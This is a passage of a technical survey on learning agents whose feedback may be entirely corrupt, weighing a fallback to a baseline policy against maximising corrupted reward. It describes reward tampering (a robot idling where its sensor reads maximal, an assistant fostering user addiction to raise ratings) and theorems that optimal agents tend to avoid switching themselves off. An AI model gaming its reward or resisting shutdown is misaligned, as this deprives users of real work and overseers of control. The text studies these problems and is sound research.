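# What a learning agent should do when all its feedback may be corrupt: fall back to a baseline policy or maximise the corrupted reward

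## An agent whose every source of feedback may be wrong

A learning agent is a program that improves at a task by acting, receiving feedback and adjusting how it acts. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such agents, the feedback is usually a number called the reward, and the agent tries to collect as much of it as it can. Feedback can be wrong because sensors fail, programs contain bugs, and the people who judge an agent's work make mistakes or have interests of their own. Most methods for coping with bad feedback rely on some other feedback that is still good. When none of it is good, the agent can keep maximising the reward it receives, or it can stop acting on feedback and follow a baseline policy that its designers chose beforehand, such as acting at random, doing nothing, imitating a trusted person or asking for help.

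Every evening, a cleaning robot's owner gives it a score between 0 and 1 for the state of the house. The robot is the agent and the score is its reward. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, possibly at random, such as "vacuum every room, then mop the kitchen" or "toss a coin to decide which room to clean". If the best available policy would earn 0.9 an evening and the robot's present policy earns 0.6, then over thirty evenings the robot earns 30 × 0.3 = 9 points less than it would have with the best policy. This difference is its regret. The robot cannot calculate its regret because it does not know what the best policy would have earned.

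### True reward and observed reward

So far, the owner's score has measured what the owner wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. It separates the true reward, which measures what the designers want but is not directly visible to the agent, from the observed reward, which is the feedback the agent receives. In one of its examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits when the robot stands in the shower, and gives the maximum reading for as long as the robot stays there, even though the house gets no cleaner.

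Their model starts from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a learning task, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state. They add a corruption function C, which maps the true reward R(s) in a state s to the observed reward C_s(R(s)). In the shower, C_s returns 1 whatever the true reward is, and wherever the sensor works, C_s returns the true reward. The result is a corrupt reward Markov decision process. The agent sees states, its own actions and observed rewards, but cannot observe R or C directly. It may know that its process belongs to a certain class without knowing which member of the class it is.

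Regret in this model counts only true reward. G(π) is the true reward that a policy π can expect to collect over a fixed period. The regret of π is the largest G that any policy achieves, minus G(π), and its worst-case regret is the largest regret it has in any environment in the class. For example, a clean kitchen might have a true and observed reward of 0.8 per step, while the shower has a true reward of 0 and an observed reward of 1. A robot that spends 100 steps in the shower then observes 100 points, earns none and has a regret of 80. Standing in the shower is the corrupted optimum, the policy that earns the most observed reward when that reward is corrupt.

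Corruption here means any systematic difference between observed and true reward, whether from error, bias or manipulation. This excludes ordinary noise, because a sensor that sometimes reads a little high and sometimes a little low gives the right average over many readings. The sensor in the shower reads 1 every time, so taking more readings does not correct the error.

Corruption can also affect feedback other than numerical scores. In *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the agent sends a query, a feedback provider composes a true answer, and a corruption function may alter the answer before it arrives. The answer can be a rating, a demonstration or a piece of advice. One example is a personal assistant program that learns from its user's ratings. If the program makes its user dependent on addictive games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings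 go up. In such a setting, the agent can influence every channel through which anyone might describe the task to it. *REALab* keeps the true reward for evaluation and the feedback for learning. Researchers can therefore measure regret in a simulation, where they write the true reward themselves and withhold it from the agent. Outside a simulation, there may be no efficient way to compute the true reward.

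The robot in the shower faces partial corruption, because its readings in the kitchen are still right. Under total corruption, no source of feedback tracks the true reward. The next section covers a theorem by Everitt and colleagues on how little any agent can guarantee without assumptions about the corruption.

### Three kinds of total corruption

Much feedback comes from evaluators, the people or models that judge what an agent does. In *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) write each evaluator's score as the sum of the true reward, that evaluator's bias, and noise. A truthful evaluator has a bias close to zero. Under total corruption, no evaluator is truthful, and the right response depends on the form of the bias.

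In the simplest case, the feedback is unrelated to the true reward. For example, a loose cable transmits static, or a rater clicks through a questionnaire without reading it. An agent that maximises this feedback settles on whichever action happened to get high readings, which is no more likely to be good or bad than any other. Discarding the feedback loses no information, and any knowledge from elsewhere, however slight, is a better guide.

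Feedback can also serve a goal other than accuracy, and flattery is the usual example. The sycophantic evaluators that Ghasemi and Crowley describe reward actions that confirm what the agent is already inclined to do. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) treats a more familiar form, in which evaluators agree with a user's stated beliefs instead of reporting the truth. Because their errors follow those beliefs, they do not cancel out, and an agent can look well calibrated on average while it goes wrong on the questions where bad evaluators dominate. Evaluators can also mislead an agent without bad motives. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that reports whether a piece of code is correct to an evaluator who cannot observe the answer. Training then rewards the agent for matching the evaluator's verdict, which may be far from the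 truth if the evaluator is fallible.

Such feedback does less harm the more the two goals overlap. When a user's beliefs are true, for example, an answer that flatters the user is also correct. This accidental agreement makes the corruption hard to notice, and it means the agent can lose something useful by ignoring the feedback. Audits, which are occasional checks against a source assumed to be truthful, help. An agent with several evaluators can give each one a trust weight, which is the evaluator's share of influence on learning, and lower the weight of any evaluator whose scores disagree with the audits.

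Inverted feedback is worse for a maximiser because better actions get lower scores. Ghasemi and Crowley give their adversarial evaluators a bias of −C times the true reward, where C is a constant (unrelated to the corruption function above). Ignoring noise, the score is then (1 − C) times the true reward. With C = 0.5, the evaluator halves every score, which keeps the actions in the same order, so a maximiser still picks the right one. With C = 1, the score is only noise. Scores are inverted only when C exceeds 1, so an evaluator can be adversarial by this formula and do no damage.

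During the work behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a code change accidentally inverted the reward used to train a language model by flipping its sign. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for drifting away from natural language. The model learned to write natural language with negative sentiment, which was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A small amount of data can also invert a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score the output of other models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain inverted its preferences in seven others.

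Partial inversion is more common. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call flipped labels ubiquitous in human preference data and model the probability of a flip as varying from one comparison to the next. If the probability were the same for every comparison and below one half, most labels would still be right and more data would help. At one half the labels would carry no information, and above it most would be inverted.

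An inverted signal holds as much information as a truthful one, but an agent can correct it by changing the sign only if it knows the signal is inverted. Changing the sign doesn't help when feedback is bad in some other way. If the feedback rewarded flattery, for example, an agent that reversed it would contradict users even when they were right. *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that faulty reasoning does not reliably produce false conclusions, so negating them does not reliably produce true ones. Random answers to true-or-false questions are right about half the time, and reversing them doesn't change that.

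An evaluator's kind can depend on the task. In one simulation by Ghasemi and Crowley, "lazy" evaluators penalise a hopping robot for moving. Their own goal is rest, but because the task is to move forward, their feedback is in effect inverted. If the task were to stand still, their feedback would be excellent.

### What each response risks

Fallback is the switch from acting on feedback to following the baseline policy. One form is abstention, in which the agent declines to answer or to act on a task. Falling back makes the agent less useful. A cleaning robot that stays on its charging dock avoids flooding the bathroom but leaves it dirty. If the feedback was sound, the agent has discarded what it needed to do its job. A baseline policy can also do damage itself, depending on the task, so acting at random is tolerable for a program choosing songs but dangerous for one steering a car.

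An agent that maximises the corrupted reward can still use whatever useful information the feedback contains. The risk is that it pursues the wrong goal, in which case being more skilled makes the outcome worse. The language model with the flipped reward, for example, produced such bad output because it could still write coherently.

Two rules for choosing under uncertainty recur in the literature, and they can lead to different choices here. Suppose the cleaning robot cannot tell whether its feedback is sound. If it is sound, maximising yields a true reward of 0.9 a day and waiting on the dock yields 0.1. If it is corrupt, maximising yields 0, waiting still yields 0.1, and the best policy, which the robot cannot find, would yield 0.5. Under maximin, the robot picks the option with the best worst outcome, so it waits (0.1 against 0). Under minimax regret, it picks the option with the smallest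 possible worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy. It therefore maximises, since its regret is then at most 0.5, whereas waiting has a regret of 0.8 if the feedback is sound. If the best policy under corrupt feedback would yield 0.9 instead of 0.5, the robot would wait under minimax regret too. The choice under minimax regret therefore depends on how much reward the designers believe the agent could have achieved, as well as on how badly they fear each option could turn out.

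### The origin of the fail-safe default

Computer security has a well-known version of the idea that a system in doubt should fall back to something harmless. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers, and credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. Their rule was to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". A user starts with no access to a file, and the system grants access only when it finds a condition that allows it.

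They gave two practical reasons. The first is that designers of a large system will overlook some of the objects in it, and access to those objects should be denied. The second is that a broken mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should get in, which someone soon notices, whereas a broken mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which can go unnoticed in normal use. This second reason carries over well to learning agents. People will complain about an idle robot the same day, but they may not notice that anything is wrong with the robot in the shower, because its score is perfect.

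The analogy is also weaker because refusing access to a file leaves the file where it is, while an agent in the middle of a task may have no equivalent way of leaving things alone. Even with files, refusing access can do harm. Saltzer and Schroeder counted preventing an authorised user from reaching information as a security violation in its own right.

Engineers use "fail-safe" more broadly. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines it as "capable of preserving safety in the case of failure" and adds that the safe conditions must be defined for each application. An engineering standard from Los Alamos National Laboratory uses the term for a system that reaches a safe state, and stays safe, when a component loses its activation energy. Lost power is comparatively easy to detect, but corrupt reward arrives in the same form as sound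 reward. It therefore resembles the harder case in IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems*, in which a subsystem keeps running and produces incorrect outputs.

A system can also keep operating after a fault. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one that poses no unreasonable risk, and classifies systems by how they behave under a particular combination of faults. A fail-safe system stops performing its function and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state. A fail-degraded system stays safe but continues at reduced performance, such as a car engine that runs at reduced speed. A fail-operational system stays safe and continues at full performance. A system that cannot maintain a safe state is fail-unsafe.

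Their example of electronic steering shows why a fallback has to be judged together with the system around it. Two motors turn the wheels, and one responds to a fault by going slack. If the other can supply all the force that steering requires, the steering is fail-operational. If it can supply less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Without a second motor, the same response would leave the car without steering. Likewise, an automated car that pulls over depends on other drivers to adapt.

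By these definitions, an agent that stops working is fail-safe only if its idleness poses no unreasonable risk. An agent that goes on maximising corrupt reward keeps operating but is not fail-operational, because its observed reward can stay high after it has stopped doing the job. A random policy fits these definitions badly, because an agent that acts at random has not stopped acting. Ghasemi and Crowley nevertheless call a random policy a fail-safe state. They claim, based on simulations that a later section examines, that when every evaluator is biased their learning agent withdraws its trust from all of them and defaults to this policy.

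## Theory: why feedback alone cannot show that it is corrupt

An agent can withdraw its trust from every evaluator only if it can find out that all of them are biased. Feedback alone cannot show this, because any readings the agent receives could come from a world in which they are accurate or from one in which they are badly wrong. Several theorems make this idea exact, and their proofs all use a pair of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart.

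### The No Free Lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues named their version after earlier "no free lunch" theorems about optimisation. They let rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and assume nothing about the corruption, so the agent might face any true reward function combined with any corruption function. They prove that every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy.

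The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. If the original environment has true reward R(s) and corruption function C_s in state s, the mirror image has true reward 1 − R(s), so good states become bad and vice versa. Its corruption function maps a true reward x to C_s(1 − x). In state s the agent therefore observes C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)), the same reward as in the original environment.

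Since all the readings match, any policy visits the same states with the same probabilities in both environments. The two true rewards add up to 1 at every step. Therefore, if a policy's expected true reward over t steps is G in the first environment, it is t − G in the mirror image.

Let M and m be the highest and lowest expected true reward that any policy can get in the first environment. The policy's regret there is M − G. In the mirror image, the policy that was worst becomes the best and gets t − m, so the regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the policy does, so the larger must be at least (M − m)/2. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the first environment, applying the argument to the environment where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

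In the house with the faulty shower sensor, the kitchen is worth 0.8 per step and the shower is worth 0 but reads 1. In a second house, the kitchen is worth 0.2 and the shower is worth 1, but the readings are still 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Spending 100 steps in the shower gives the robot a regret of 80 in the first house and 0 in the second. Spending them in the kitchen reverses these regrets. If the robot divides its time equally between the two rooms, its regret is 40 in both houses, and no policy has a better worst case across the two.

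People can reject the second house because they know from experience that nobody wants a robot to stand in the shower, but the robot has only its readings. Everitt and colleagues do not find their result surprising, because a class that allows every corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true reward. The proof needs much less than the theorem assumes. One environment with a large gap between its best and worst policies, together with its mirror image, is enough. To get a better guarantee, designers have to rule out one of the two on grounds other than the feedback.

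The theorem also applies to agents that ignore their feedback, so it does not support falling back to a baseline policy. Whether the baseline is better than maximising the corrupted reward depends on how much true reward the baseline earns.

### Two actions and a sure option

Suppose an agent can choose action A or action B, and its feedback favours A. In one world the feedback is right, so A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. In the other it is wrong, and the values are swapped. The agent also has a baseline, such as waiting on the dock, which is worth b in both worlds, with b between 0 and 1. The last column of the table gives the agent's expected true reward if the feedback is right with probability p.

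| Choice | Regret if feedback is right | Regret if feedback is wrong | Worst regret | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (maximise observed reward) | 0 | 1 | 1 | p |
| B (do the opposite) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sure option | 1 − b | 1 − b | 1 − b | b |

The sure option has lower worst-case regret than maximising whenever its value b is more than 0, but lower than the coin toss only if b is more than 1/2. Mixing the sure option with the coin toss doesn't help, because the mixture's worst-case regret lies between theirs.

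An agent that knows p can compare averages instead. Maximising then beats the sure option of waiting only when p exceeds b. If the feedback is right with probability 0.8, for example, the agent should act on it when waiting is worth 0.6 but not when waiting is worth 0.9. The threshold rises if acting on wrong feedback does damage. In general, if maximising yields H when the feedback is right and L when it is wrong, it beats waiting only when p exceeds (b − L)/(H − L). With H = 1, L = −9 and a harmless baseline worth 0, the agent should maximise only if it is more than 90% sure that its feedback is right.

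The agent cannot learn p from the feedback. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the probability of a world only if it is more likely in one world than in the other. Here the readings are equally likely in both, so p stays the same however many readings favour A.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Economists have studied a similar problem in the choice of public policies. The survey *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) credits Charles Manski with distinguishing, in 2000, between decisions under uncertainty and under ambiguity. Under uncertainty, enough data would eventually show which policy is best, whereas under ambiguity any amount of data can only narrow the answer to a range, a situation economists call partial identification.

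Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives such a range from missing outcomes. Suppose a robot's owner scores only 70% of evenings, those scores average 0.6, and every score must lie between 0 and 1. If nothing is known about the other evenings, the average over all evenings could be anywhere from 0.42 (if the unscored evenings are all worth 0) to 0.72 (if they are all worth 1). The range is 0.3 wide, which is the share of outcomes missing. If all the outcomes are missing, the range runs from 0 to 1. An agent with totally corrupt feedback and no assumptions is in the same position.

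Now suppose that the status quo is worth 0.7 and an alternative could be worth anything from 0 to 1. Under maximin, the agent compares the worst outcomes, 0.7 and 0, and keeps the status quo. Under minimax regret, it compares the most it could miss out on with each choice. Its worst regret is 0.3 if it keeps the status quo, because the alternative could be worth 1, and 0.7 if it switches, because the alternative could be worth 0. An agent that must pick one or the other therefore keeps the status quo under this rule too.

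The agent can do better by choosing at random. If it picks the alternative with probability d, its expected regret is 0.3 × (1 − d) when the alternative is worth 1 and 0.7 × d when the alternative is worth 0. Raising d lowers the first and raises the second, so the worst-case regret is smallest when the two are equal, at d = 0.3, where both are 0.21. Manski's earlier *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula, in which the best probability of switching is the largest regret from wrongly staying divided by the sum of that regret and the largest regret from wrongly switching.

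The figure of 0.21 is an average. An agent that switches on 30% of evenings will come close to it over many evenings, but one that makes a single choice can still lose the full 0.7. The best probability of switching also depends heavily on the range that the designers allow. If the alternative could be as bad as −9, the largest regret from switching is 9.7, and the agent should switch with a probability of only 0.03.

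Maximin does not always favour the status quo. If the agent must choose between A and B and has no sure option, either action could be worth 0, but tossing a coin has an expected value of 1/2 in both worlds. Both rules then recommend the coin toss. An agent that maximises its expected reward never needs to randomise, because one of its options is at least as good as any mixture of them.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) studies the same choice when noisy data leave it unclear whether a new policy is better than the existing one. It proves that no decision rule in its setting is dominated by another, that is, by one that does at least as well in every possible world and better in some. An agent therefore cannot dismiss either maximising or falling back as plainly inferior, and has to bring in a criterion such as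 maximin or minimax regret. Under maximin, a policy maker keeps the status quo whatever the data. Under minimax regret, when the range of possible effects is wide enough, infinitely many rules are optimal, and all of them randomise for at least some data. Two such rules can lead to quite different policies from the same data.

To narrow the choice, they identified the optimal rule that randomises least often. In one application, a government wants to use results from other countries to decide on a policy at home, and it assumes a limit on how much the effect can differ between countries with different characteristics. When the possible effects range widely enough, the rule can be written using the estimated bounds on the effect at home, and the government randomises only if those bounds include both benefit and harm. The data from abroad are informative only because of the assumed limit.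 Stoye derived a minimax-regret rule for noisy samples in 2012, and according to *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Yata extended it to a more general class of problems in 2025.

The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1951 that maximin is "ultrapessimistic", since it can lead someone to ignore any amount of relevant evidence. This objection is strong when the evidence is good, but much weaker under total corruption, when there is no good evidence to ignore. An agent that doesn't know whether its feedback is corrupt may still throw away sound information by using maximin. Minimax regret takes that loss into account, but it sometimes leads the agent to act on feedback that is entirely wrong.

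### Panels with an honest minority

In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley argue that comparing the reports of several evaluators fails when honest evaluators are a minority on the questions that matter. Their decoupling theorem covers the case where fewer than half of the evaluators are honest in a share μ of all rounds. According to the theorem, there are then two worlds with the same distribution of reports but different best actions, where the best action is better by at least Δ. Any agent without audits therefore has a worst-case regret of at least ¼ΔμT over T rounds.

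The published proof does not establish this. It uses two actions and two possible worlds. With Δ = 0.4, the first action is worth 0.7 and the second 0.3 in the first world, and these values are swapped in the second world. Honest evaluators report the true values plus noise, while adversarial evaluators report 0.3 for the first action and 0.7 for the second in both worlds. If two of ten evaluators are honest, the first action gets two scores near 0.7 and eight near 0.3 in the first world. In the second world, the honest evaluators also report about 0.3, so all ten scores are near 0.3. The first action's average score is 0.38 in the first world and 0.30 in the second, so an agent that tries it often enough can tell which world it is in.

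The proof relies on a symmetry that swaps the honest and adversarial reports between the worlds, but the construction lacks this symmetry because its adversarial reports never change. Changing them would not be enough either, because the swap would turn two scores of 0.7 and eight of 0.3 into eight of 0.7 and two of 0.3.

A different construction works. Let two evaluators always report the values from the first world, two others always report the values from the second, and the remaining six report 0.5 for both actions, all with the same noise. Every evaluator's reports then have the same distribution in both worlds. Exactly two of the ten are honest in each world, because each pair is honest only in the world whose values it reports and the other six are always wrong by 0.2. Those six would count as honest only under a very loose standard. The same arrangement works for any honest share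 up to one half. It fails above one half because two separate groups cannot both contain most of the evaluators.

If the agent picks the first action with probability q in a disputed round, its expected regret is (1 − q)Δ in the first world and qΔ in the second. These add up to Δ, so the larger is at least Δ/2. Ghasemi and Crowley halve this figure again, apparently by mistake, since their own expression (1 − q) + q equals 1. The corrected bound is therefore ½ΔμT, twice the published one. With Δ = 0.4, disputes in a tenth of the rounds and 1,000 rounds, the agent's expected regret is at least 20 points in at least one world.

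In the repaired version, dishonest evaluators only need to match honest ones in number, provided the rest report nothing useful. The mean and median of the ten scores are then about 0.5 for both actions, so neither gives the agent a reason to prefer one action over the other.

If an agent's evaluators disagree and it assumes that they are all judging the same thing, it can conclude that at least one of them is wrong, but it can't tell which. When they agree, it can't tell whether they are all right or all share the same bias.

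### Fixed data and corruption budgets

Some agents learn offline, using only records of past actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if those records don't cover all the possible actions well, an agent cannot do well on both clean and corrupted data unless it knows which it has.

Suppose a learner has 1,000 records of two actions. Ten are of the first action, and all show a reward of 1. The other 990 are of the second action and show an average reward of 1/2. The first action is worth 1 if the data are clean, but it may be worth 0 if an adversary changed all ten of its records. A learner whose results on clean data approach the best possible as its data grow has to choose the first action, so it loses 1/2 if those records are corrupt. A learner that chooses the second action for safety loses 1/2 if the data are clean.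 The adversary's success depends partly on how many records of the first action the sample happens to contain, so the theorem states that the loss occurs with probability at least 1/4 (the accompanying explanation gives 1/2).

Only 1% of the records in this example are corrupt, but they are all the records the agent has of one action. Zhang and colleagues offer an algorithm that handles such gaps if it is given an upper limit on the corrupted share. It subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of actions with few records. An agent that learns online can instead try both actions equally often. An adversary who can corrupt 1% of all readings can then corrupt at most 2% of the readings for the first action. Trying an action more often helps only if most of the new readings are sound.

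Many guarantees for online agents depend on a corruption budget C, which limits the total corruption over T rounds. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives an algorithm that doesn't need to know C and has regret of order √T + C in environments with a finite number of states and actions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is 150 when T = 10,000 and C = 50. If every round is fully corrupt, C is 10,000 and the bound is 10,100. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can have a regret above 10,000, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

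Some earlier bounds had C² in place of C, so they guaranteed nothing once the corruption budget reached about √T, or 100 rounds in this example. The new bound is much better, but it also guarantees nothing when all the feedback is corrupt. A better algorithm would not fix this, because the bound's dependence on C already matches a known lower bound on regret.

The method also depends on sound feedback. Wei and colleagues run several copies of a learning algorithm, each with a different assumed level of corruption. They stop a copy with a low assumed level when it collects much less reward than one with a higher level. They compare observed rewards, so if all of those are corrupt, the comparison that should reveal a wrong assumption is corrupt too.

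Guarantees for learning from human comparisons have the same limit. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) consider an agent that receives one comparison in each of K episodes, and an adversary who can flip up to C of them. The agent tries to improve the average of its worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth. Its regret bound has one term that grows with √K and another proportional to C, and focusing on the worst tenth multiplies the second term by ten. When C equals K, the bound grows in proportion to K, so the agent may never improve. The agent cannot fix this by reversing every label, because the adversary may have flipped none of them.

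### What outside information changes

Designers can supply the missing information by ruling out some forms of corruption. The positive results of Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are certainly free of corruption, such as the laboratory where the designers built the robot, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. If there are no such safe states and q equals the total number of states, the assumption excludes nothing and the No Free Lunch theorem applies again. They also considered the simpler assumption that observed and true reward never differ by more than some small amount, but all of their examples violate it.

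Even a correct assumption doesn't guarantee a good result. Everitt and colleagues showed that agents that use Bayesian reasoning to correct for the corruption can have almost the largest possible regret even when the number of corrupt states is limited.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes instead that true reward changes gradually from one state to the next, while corrupt readings stand out as spikes. Its algorithm looks for pairs of states whose observed rewards differ by more than the distance between them allows, and removes the states with the worst violations until no violations remain. In one small simulated grid, an ordinary agent observed an average total reward of 73 but earned a true reward of 48. An agent with the detector earned 64, the same as an agent trained on the true reward, but took 1.8 times as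 many episodes. The paper's assumptions require at least one uncorrupted state. They also exclude smooth corruption such as the mirror image in the No Free Lunch proof, where no state stands out because 1 − R changes exactly as gradually as R.

An ordinary robot learns the reward for being in the shower from readings it takes there, where its sensor is broken. Decoupled feedback lets it learn about the shower while it is somewhere else. If it receives reports on the shower from 2q + 1 different places and at most q of those places are corrupt, most of the reports are right.

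*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to actions. Its agent takes one action and asks its supervisor about another, drawn independently from the same policy. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for working and 0 for pressing a button that adds 10 to any score the agent receives. An ordinary agent gets 1 when it works and 10 when it presses the button, so it learns to press. If a decoupled agent presses the button half the time, the button adds an average of 5 points whichever action the agent asks about. Working then averages 6 and pressing averages 5, so the agent learns to work.

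The proof by Uesato and colleagues holds only if the corruption adds the same amount to every answer in a given state. If the corruption replaces every answer with the same number, the agent learns nothing, and if it reverses the answers, the agent learns to press the button. Their theory also assumes that the supervisor's original answers are accurate, so decoupling protects those answers from the agent's influence but cannot correct the supervisor's mistakes.

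Audits are the most direct remedy, because an audit can have different results in two worlds that produce the same feedback. In the disputed rounds of the decoupling theorem, the agent can tell which world it is in from a single audit that reliably shows whether an action is good. But if the agent gets an audit in 5% of rounds, and 10% of rounds are disputed, it waits 200 rounds on average for an audit of a disputed one.

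An audit also helps only where the auditor can find out the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that training based only on an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee that the agent is honest, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that reports its beliefs and one that predicts the evaluator's verdict can behave identically in training and differ later, on questions the evaluator gets wrong. Similarly, good audit results on questions people can check do not show that the feedback is sound on questions they cannot check.

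An audit can give an agent a reason to change p, the probability that its feedback is right. Suppose that p starts at 0.8 and the sure option is worth 0.6, so the agent acts on its feedback. An audit that is right 90% of the time then finds that the favoured action is bad. By Bayes' rule, p falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, which is below 0.6, so the agent should fall back. The evidence for the 90% figure must come from another source, because the feedback being audited cannot establish it.

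Without audits, the agent's choice depends on what its designers believed at the start. If they set p at 0.5 in this example, it falls back from the first round. If they set p at 0.8 and assume that each reading is as likely under corrupt feedback as under sound feedback, it never falls back. For the agent to follow the feedback at first and fall back later, the designers have to give it either a check they trust or some expectation of what corrupt feedback looks like, for example that a perfect score at every step suggests a broken sensor.

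## Theory: what a reward maximiser and a baseline policy each do without information

In a single choice, maximising feedback that is unrelated to the true reward is the same as choosing at random. Suppose a cleaning robot can do one of four jobs, worth 1, 0.2, 0 and 0 to its owner, and its sensor produces only noise. Each job is equally likely to get the highest reading, so a robot that maximises its reading earns 0.3 on average. A robot that ignores the sensor and picks a job at random also averages 0.3.

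The two policies can still carry different risks. If the fault is stable and the same job gets the highest reading every evening, the maximiser does that job every evening. Over thirty evenings it earns 30 with probability 1/4, 6 with probability 1/4 and nothing with probability 1/2. The random policy keeps changing jobs and usually earns fairly close to 9. Both have an expected total of 9, but an owner who could not tolerate a month of useless work would prefer the random policy.

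### The break-even point

Usually the designers are unsure whether the feedback is noise. Let c be the probability that it is, and let m be the average true reward of the action the agent then chooses. If sound feedback leads the agent to the best action, worth 1, maximising earns (1 − c) + cm on average. It beats a baseline worth b when

(1 − c) + cm > b, or equivalently c < (1 − b)/(1 − m), provided m is below 1.

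With m = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the limit on c is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Below that limit, the robot should keep following its score even if the score is more likely than not to be noise. The limit is the earlier threshold for p with H = 1, L = m and p = 1 − c. The table gives the limit for other values.

| Average value of an action chosen on noise (m) | Baseline worth 0.3 | Baseline worth 0.5 | Baseline worth 0.9 |
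|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| −9 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If the baseline policy acts at random, b equals m and the limit is 1. The maximiser therefore does at least as well as the random policy on average, and better if there is any chance that the feedback is sound. In a one-step choice, falling back to random action improves the average only when the feedback may be worse than noise. A baseline such as waiting on the dock can do better than random action because its value does not depend on m.

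### Why many steps change the comparison

A maximiser can be more likely than a random policy to reach a distant state, because it can keep heading for that state over many steps. Suppose a valve in the basement floods the house, and to reach it the robot must choose correctly between two moves ten times in a row. A random policy gets there on a given attempt with probability 1/1,024. If the house has twenty places the robot could end up, and a stable fault is equally likely to give any of them the highest reading, a maximiser heads for the valve with probability 1/20.

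The same persistence helps the maximiser reach good outcomes that take ten steps, so whether it does better or worse than the random policy depends on what the distant states are like. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses methods based on the observation that people have generally already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If so, a large change made without information is more likely to do harm than good, and an agent that can reliably make large changes is more dangerous than one that acts at random.

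### The option-keeping theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied what optimal policies have in common when the reward function could be almost anything. Their main example is a small graph of states, which can easily be pictured as a house. A robot starts in the hall and has three possible first moves, none of which it can undo.

| First move | What lies beyond it | Where the robot can stay |
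|---|---|---|
| Off switch | The off state | The off state |
| Left | A landing and two rooms | One room (to revisit the other, it has to go back and forth) |
| Right | A landing and two rooms | Either room |

They define the power of a state as the reward an agent can expect to collect from there onwards, averaged over a range of reward functions. The formula is (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)], where V*(s) is the total reward the best policy collects from state s and R(s) is the reward for already being in s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

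Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1. The off state has a power of 1/2, the average of such a number. The rooms on the right have a power of 2/3, because the robot can stay in whichever is better, and the better of two such numbers averages 2/3. The rooms on the left have a power of 7/12, because the robot can spend at most half its time in the second room.

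The theorem does not depend on this distribution. If we reassign any reward function's values to the states in every possible order, at least as many of the resulting versions make going right optimal as make going left optimal. The robot can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, so swapping the rewards on the left with those on the right turns any version that strictly favours going left into one that strictly favours going right. Each version that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right.

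Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthened the count in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. The robot can stay in four places, and if all the rewards differ, the off state has the highest reward in a quarter of the reshuffled versions. Avoiding the off switch therefore gives the best long-run average in at least three-quarters of them. A policy that picks its first move at random presses the switch a third of the time. Adding rooms makes the maximiser less likely to switch itself off, but doesn't affect the random policy as long as there are only three first moves. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, which has thousands of possible end states, dying at once is optimal for perhaps one reward function in a million.

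Staying on the dock for good also means remaining in a single state, so most reward functions make that suboptimal too. An agent that maximises a stable but meaningless reward is therefore unlikely to arrive at the cautious baseline by accident. But keeping options open is not always harmful. A robot that moves at random has no tendency to avoid breaking a vase, but Turner and colleagues point out that an optimal robot tends not to break one straight away, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

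The theorem covers optimal policies in fully observable environments with finitely many states. It ranks two sets of options only if one contains a copy of the other.

### Objections to the theorem

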